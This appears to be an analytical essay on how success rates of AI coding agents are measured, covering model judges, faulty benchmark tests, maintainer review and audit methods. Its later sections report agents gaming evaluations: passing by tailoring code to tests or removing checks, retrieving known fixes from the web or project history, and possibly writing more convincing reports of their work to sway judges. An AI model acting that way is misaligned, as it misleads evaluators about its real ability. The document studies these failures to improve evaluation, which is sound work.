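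The expertise ratings are not fully independent of the judged outcomes, either, because both come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert.

Companies also update their scaffolds, and the records can't separate the effect of a new scaffold from that of a new model unless the old and new scaffolds are in use at the same time.

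### A model as the judge

A coding agent's measured success rate can depend more on how strictly success is defined than on which agent did the work. In Anthropic's study, a model measured "judged success" by classifying the person's outcome as success, partial success or failure, based on the whole transcript. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or explicit confirmation from the user. In sessions where people in software occupations produced code, 89% were at least partial successes and 34% were verified successes.

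Some of the sessions that make up the gap between those two figures succeeded only in part, and others may have succeeded fully without leaving evidence. People in management occupations had the highest verified success rate in such sessions, slightly above software engineers. According to the study, managers may direct agents well, but they may also be more likely to tell Claude when they got what they asked for.

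The standard behind Anthropic's 76% lies between the two, because it excludes partial success but does not require a passing test or commit. Since the standards, users and tasks all differ, the 76% is not comparable with the 89% or the 34%.

A judge can make mistakes in both directions. If s is the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and b the share of failures that it also accepts, then

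measured rate = a × s + b × (1 − s)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures, and that agents gain 2.2 in log-odds on both open-ended and easy tasks.

| Tier | True rate | Measured rate | Measured gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 26% to 76% | 39.5% to 77.0% | 1.6 |
| Easy | 90% to 98.8% | 87.5% to 94.1% | 0.8 |

The judge makes progress look twice as fast on open-ended tasks as on easy ones, although the agent improved equally on both. Because the judge rejects one real success in 20, the measured rate cannot exceed 95%. On a chart, this cap would look like a limit on the agent's reliability.

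If the judge's error rates stay constant, they make a real gain look smaller, but if they change over time, they can make a gain appear where there is none. Suppose agents succeed half the time throughout, and the judge accepts every real success. If it also accepts 10% of failures at first and 40% later, because newer agents write more convincing reports of their work, the measured success rate rises from 55% to 70%. A judge that reads only the transcript may also miss a fault that someone discovers the next day and fixes in a new session.

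Anthropic has published one check, from a related test, on whether a Claude judge is biased towards Claude. The test used 129 moments from researchers' sessions, each just before the person took an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong. The judge preferred the model's step in only about 20% of these cases, so it doesn't simply favour Claude. The check doesn't show how often the judge is right, and it covered comparisons of next steps rather than grades for finished sessions.

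The larger study's checks have similar limits. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the labels for type of work but not the judgments of success. The classifiers' labels also matched a stronger model's on most sessions, although two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

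### What benchmarks leave out

Workplace records cover jobs that would be hard to turn into a benchmark, such as finding out why a live cluster keeps crashing. Many tasks involve newly written private code, so models cannot have memorised the answers. The records also show when people step in, so OpenAI's data can separate tasks that succeeded with help from those that failed. A benchmark usually gives the same score to an agent that needs one small hint and an agent that is nowhere near a solution.

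A successful session may still fall short of professional work. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

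High success rates in company records are compatible with that result, because staff choose which tasks to delegate and can leave out those they expect an agent to fail. An employer testing a candidate against the standard for a whole job would include those tasks.

### Replaying old tasks and auditing sessions

Replaying old tasks would help show whether success rates rose because agents improved or because the work got easier. The company would save a random sample of one month's requests, along with the code as it was then, and later run both old and new agents on them. Doing the same with recent requests would let it fill in a table like this one. The 26% and 76% are Anthropic's rates for the open-ended tier, and the other two figures are invented.

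| | Tasks from November 2025 | Tasks from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from November 2025 | 26% | 35% |
| Agent from May 2026 | 66% | 76% |

In this example, the newer agent is ahead by 1.7 in log-odds on the old tasks and by 1.8 on the new ones. Most of the total gain of 2.2 therefore comes from the agent. The rest comes from easier tasks or better instructions, since both agents do better on the new tasks than on the old ones.

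With each release, Anthropic gives Claude the same code for training a small model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by about 3 times on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Changes in delegation can't explain this improvement, but the test covers a single, well-defined job.

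The next-step test is closer to open-ended work. On the same 129 moments, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a gain of about 0.5 in log-odds, much less than the gain of 2.2 in the open-ended tier over roughly the same period. The smaller gain doesn't show that the larger one is inflated, because the two tests measure different things. Models may have improved less at choosing a good next step than at carrying out the work.

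Some sessions are hard to replay. To replay the crashing training jobs, Anthropic would have to recreate the cluster and the faulty upgrade. Sessions with several exchanges are also difficult, because the user's second message responds to what the first agent did and may make no sense if a different agent did something else. An evaluator could keep only tasks that one request fully describes, but that would exclude some of the most open-ended ones.

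To test the judge, engineers could grade a random sample of sessions from each tier without knowing which model did the work or what the judge decided. Comparing their grades with the judge's would give estimates of a and b, which the company could use to correct the published rates. The person who made the request is often the best grader, particularly a few weeks later, when it is clear whether the code still works and whether anyone uses it.

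Outsiders need access to the sessions to do any of this, and even then the public may see little of the evidence. Much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not weigh them without seeing the redacted material.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. The evaluators would have about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams and would track measures such as the share of research that AI does. If they also chose which sessions to audit, the company could not select the ones that made its agents look best.

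## Evidence from checks of individual passes and failures

Unlike most sessions inside AI companies, public benchmarks can be audited by anyone, because their tasks and tests are published, often with full records of agents' attempts. Several teams have used these records to check whether attempts were correctly marked as passes or failures. Their findings matter most when a success rate is close to 0% or 100%, because a few wrong verdicts can then outnumber the real successes or failures.

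### Simple fixes that no agent found

Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for simple tasks that agents still fail. On SWE-bench Verified, all 19 of their agents failed 55 tasks and all 19 passed another 29. Of the 55 failed tasks, 12 have a human fix that changes ten lines or fewer in a single file. Annotators had expected four of these to take under 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour. The researchers compared these 12 with the 25 always-passed tasks that met the same limits. The fixes averaged 4.8 changed lines for the failed tasks and 3.8 for the passed ones.

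The passed and failed tasks were compared on 90 features, such as the length of the bug report. Five features differed at the 5% significance level, but 90 comparisons would produce four or five such differences by chance. Only the clearest difference is hard to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). The fix had to turn an average of 2.4 tests from failing to passing in the failed tasks, compared with 1.2 in the passed tasks. But three of the 12 failed tasks had only one such test, so the number of tests can't fully explain the failures.

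The researchers then read the best agents' attempts at the 12 tasks. The agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to poor architectural judgement. Usually the agent changed the code where the problem appeared instead of the code that caused it, as in the Matplotlib task with the doubling resolution. In one of the other two failures, the agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it. In the other, it used the wrong commands for TeX, a typesetting language.

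This explanation assumes that the tests are right. Comparing a repair in an unexpected place with the human fix doesn't show whether the repair is bad engineering or a valid alternative that the tests don't allow for. The failures may also be partly due to chance, because each agent tried each task only once. If every agent had a 5% chance of solving a task, all 19 would fail it 38% of the time.

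By September 2026 the best agents were failing only about 15 of the 500 tasks, so they must have solved at least 40 of the 55 that all 19 agents had failed, although the paper suggests that even top agents may not get past these failures.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the tests. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

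| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the request leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the request doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The request never mentions that name, so an agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, from the algebra library SymPy, the human fix resolved three issues. The request describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

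The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. In 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of tasks were faulty, which it considered relatively low.

OpenAI considers the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If they were all impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. An agent that scores 97% has passed at least 67 of the faulty tasks, either by guessing the hidden requirement or by remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the request doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

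OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

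Other audits of the same benchmark gave very different figures. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a cleaned-up version that drops 89 tasks and repairs another 391, together 66% of the original. The figures differ partly because a task can need repair and still be solvable.

A faulty task can also produce correct verdicts. An agent that misunderstands the bug in Pylint deserves to fail, whatever the function is called. Correct attempts can pass despite a vague request. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, have underspecified requests. On the two it examined closely, every audited attempt passed the official tests. The tests for one of these tasks covered only a case where both readings of the request give the same result.

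### Passing code that maintainers would not merge

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compared automatic tests with human review using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that is now far from the frontier. The model attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and found that none was ready to merge, even the four that had passed the tests.

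One of those four lacked part of the core function. All four had inadequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that making them ready to merge would take an average of 26 minutes each, while the original maintainers had spent 1.3 hours on a typical issue. Four passes are too few to estimate how often passing attempts are ready to merge. Even if half of them were, there would be a 6% chance of four rejections out of four.

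METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives a usable rate, though the newest model it tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also from 2025. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers weren't told which patches were human. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled all the results to that baseline.

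After this adjustment, maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Using the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points and reduced Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks from about 50 minutes to about 8. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's standards.

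METR points out that human developers usually revise their code after a review, which the agents had no chance to do. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. Both points suggest that some of the rejected patches were close to acceptable, though they don't change the one-shot rate, which depends on the first submission.

The study provides little evidence about how fast the frontier is advancing. The success rate judged by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the success rate on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had set a record on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and the standard error grew to 12.1.

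FrontierCode's scores take into account whether a maintainer would accept the code. In one task, the agent has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same, but any later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the attempt fails. It would pass a test that checked only behaviour. That would be a false pass if "success" means code that a maintainer would accept, but not if it means code that works.

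Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the announcement they apply the 81% to all misclassifications, including correct solutions that fail. They don't give either benchmark's actual rate. If SWE-Bench Pro passed 10% of bad solutions, an 81% reduction would leave FrontierCode passing 1.9%.

The benchmark's design makes a large reduction plausible. Each task's author checks the tests with a deliberately lazy solution, which should fail, and an unusual but valid one, which should pass. On complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to details such as the function names an agent chose. But Cognition was comparing its own benchmark with a competitor's, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the tasks are private.

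Stricter tests also reveal false passes when patches are judged only on whether the code works. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) summarises results from SWE-ABS, a method that generates plausible but wrong patches and then adds tests to catch them. The added tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, and all 30 entries changed rank. Some of the added tests may be too strict, in which case 20% overestimates the share of false passes.

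### Solutions that agents remember or look up

A pass with correct code can still be weak evidence of ability, because the agent may have already known the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix or details of the request for some tasks, though OpenAI doesn't say how many. GPT-5.2's 31 passes on nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 points of its score, but some of those passes may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped it pass sound tasks.

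Agents can also look up the answer during the attempt or write code that satisfies the tests without solving the problem. Both were rare in 2025. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, examined five models' attempts at 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by tailoring its code to the tests or removing checks, and o3 passed two by reading a newer version of the project.

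By mid-2026, models commonly looked up answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* audited 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, using an agent to read the transcripts. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web. The success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Jain's team at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, removed each project's history and restricted internet access.

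Discarding every pass that involved a lookup would have cut the score to about 32%. The score under sealed conditions was much higher, which suggests that Opus 4.8 could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without the lookup. The sealed setup also blocked ordinary documentation, so part of the 14-point drop may come from losing that legitimate help.

Lookups affect the slope of the frontier because newer models gain more from them. The figures below are for SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at maximum effort.

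| Model | Normal setup | Sealed setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the success rate rose by 15 points in the normal setup and by 6 in the sealed one. In log-odds, the gains were 1.2 and 0.4, so about two-thirds of the apparent progress depended on access to the internet or the project's history.

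### How wrong verdicts change a success rate

The earlier formula for a judge's mistakes applies to any scorer. With p as the true success rate, f as the false-failure rate (correct attempts rejected) and g as the false-pass rate (incorrect attempts accepted), it becomes

observed rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

If f and g are both 5%, a true success rate of 99% on easy tasks appears as about 94%, and a true rate of 5% on hard tasks appears as about 10%.

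| Out of 1,000 attempts | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed | 940.5 | 47.5 |
| Correct but failed | 49.5 | 2.5 |
| Incorrect but passed | 0.5 | 47.5 |
| Incorrect and failed | 9.5 | 902.5 |

About five out of six recorded failures on the easy tasks are false, as are half of the recorded passes on the hard tasks. Raising g to 20% would add only 0.15 points to the easy rate but 14 points to the hard one. So nearly all the distortion comes from false failures near the top of the easy curve and from false passes near the bottom of the hard curve.

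Wrong verdicts can also hide a difference in progress. In this example, f and g are again 5%.

| Tier | True rate | Observed rate | True gain in log-odds | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% to 99% | 86% to 94% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 5% to 20% | 9.5% to 23% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The agents improved half as much again on easy tasks as on hard ones, yet the observed gains are equal.

Published error rates can't always be used directly in the formula. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit by Datacurve, DeepSWE's developer, in which a language model judged attempts at 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. The reported rates of wrong passes and wrong failures were 8.5% and 24% for SWE-Bench Pro's tests, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. The two SWE-Bench Pro figures appear to be shares of all attempts, because they add up to the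 audit's total error rate.

An evaluator needs the pass rate to convert such figures into f and g. If half of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts passed, 41.5% of all attempts were correct and passed, and 24% were correct but failed, so the true success rate was 65.5%. Then f, the share of correct solutions that failed, is 24/65.5, or 37%, and g, the share of incorrect solutions that passed, is 8.5/34.5, or 25%. Both are far higher than the published figures suggest.

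METR's result uses another denominator, the attempts that passed. Suppose 66 out of 100 attempts pass and maintainers would accept half of those. Then 67 attempts are unacceptable and 33 of them passed, so g is 33/67, or 49%.

The formula treats f and g as constants, but false failures tend to cluster in faulty tasks, and some agents handle those tasks better than others. Suppose 8% of easy tasks have a hidden requirement. If an old agent never meets it and a new one always does from memory, the easy curve could rise by up to 8 points with no improvement in the agents' programming. A frontier makes this worse because it keeps only the highest score, which favours the model that benefits most from memory or lookups.

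### Which features of the curves survive

The observed rate lies between g and 1 − f, as long as the scorer accepts correct work more often than incorrect work. A very high score therefore puts an upper limit on f. Claude Opus 5 passed 98% of the shortest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the tests for those tasks can't have rejected much more than 2% of its correct solutions. A very low score limits g in the same way. Grok 4 passed 17% of the one-to-four-hour tasks, so the tests for those tasks can't have accepted much more than 17% of its incorrect solutions.

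These limits help show whether grading errors could have created the main features of the SWE-bench Verified curves. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro's results on short and long tasks was almost certainly real. In November 2025, it passed 88% of the shortest tasks and 43% of the one-to-four-hour ones. If it had been equally good at both, the tests would have had to reject at least half of its correct solutions to the longer tasks. That would be an extreme error rate, and Claude Fable 5 later passed 93% of those longer tasks.

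The rise from 17% to 93% on the longer tasks is also too large to be explained by grading errors. For the true rate to have stayed at 17%, the tests would have had to accept 92% of Fable 5's incorrect attempts. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because a remembered fix is correct code and the formula counts it as a success. Such a fix would pass better tests too, so measuring how much of the rise carries over to unfamiliar work requires new tasks.

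The date when a curve crosses 50% is fairly robust because equal values of f and g cancel out at that level, but unequal values shift it. GPT-5.3 Codex's 55% on the longer tasks in February 2026 would drop to 50% if g were 10% and f were zero. By June, Opus 4.8 had reached 74%, which would stay above 50% unless g were more than 48%. The share of attempts that produce working code therefore probably crossed 50% in the first half of 2026.

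The date is unknown for code that maintainers would merge. Fable 5's 93% would fall to 47% if maintainers rejected half of its passing solutions, as they did with the 2025 models. If g had stayed at 49%, the corrected rate would be 86%. Both assumptions fit METR's results, and nobody has published a similar review of a model as strong as Fable 5.

Measured success rates are least reliable near 0% and 100%. Opus 5 failed about four of the 194 shortest tasks, and a few faulty tests could explain all of those failures. Without reading the attempts, an evaluator can't tell whether the model has reached a reliability ceiling or the benchmark is defective. A rise from 2% to 6% on hard tasks may reflect more false passes, so evaluators shouldn't measure the lag between tiers at such low rates. Log-odds comparisons are the most affected, because they magnify small errors near 0% and 100%.

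### What an audit of the scorer should report

An audit should cover random samples of both passes and failures, separately for each difficulty tier and for both old and new models. OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it can't give the error rate for the whole benchmark. METR mostly checked passes. Its maintainers checked failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for one of them. Even if those issues were a random sample, the 95% interval for that share would run from 0.1% to 19%.

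With both samples, the evaluator can correct the score without estimating f or g:

true rate = pass rate × share of passes confirmed + failure rate × share of failures overturned

Suppose an agent passes 940 of 1,000 easy tasks. Reviewers confirm 99 of 100 randomly chosen passes and overturn 48 of the 60 failures. The corrected success rate is 94% × 99% + 6% × 80%, or 97.9%. But with one bad pass in a sample of 100, the true share of bad passes could be as high as about 5%, which would lower the corrected rate to about 94%. An easy tier has few enough failures to check them all, but a precise correction also requires checking hundreds of passes. On a hard tier with a 5% pass rate, the evaluator can check every pass instead.

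The audit should give the number of attempts in each category, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need. It should also define success and measure how consistently reviewers apply the definition. METR's baseline is a good model because maintainers accepted 68% of human code, which shows how demanding they were. OpenAI's human reviewers and investigator agents agreed on the type of fault in only 74% of cases.

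Faults in the request and faults in the tests should be counted separately, because missing information mostly causes false failures, while weak tests cause false passes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) labels each task separately for whether the request contains enough information and whether the tests are adequate. Using more than one method to look for faults also helps. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a language model that read the requests, tests and reference fixes flagged 161 tasks. Running four agents on every task and studying the results flagged 54, only 15 of which the language model had also flagged.

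Passes that involve a lookup should have their own category. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses warning signs, such as an agent inspecting the project's history, to look for "unearned" passes. It also discloses cases where its reviewers disagreed instead of dropping them. An agent may look up a fix it could have written itself, so the evaluator should rerun flagged tasks in a sealed environment before lowering the score.

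After repairing faulty tests, the evaluator should regrade the saved solutions of every model on the curve. Companies have the most reason to investigate their newest model's failures, and correcting only those would raise that model's score while leaving older models' scores too low.
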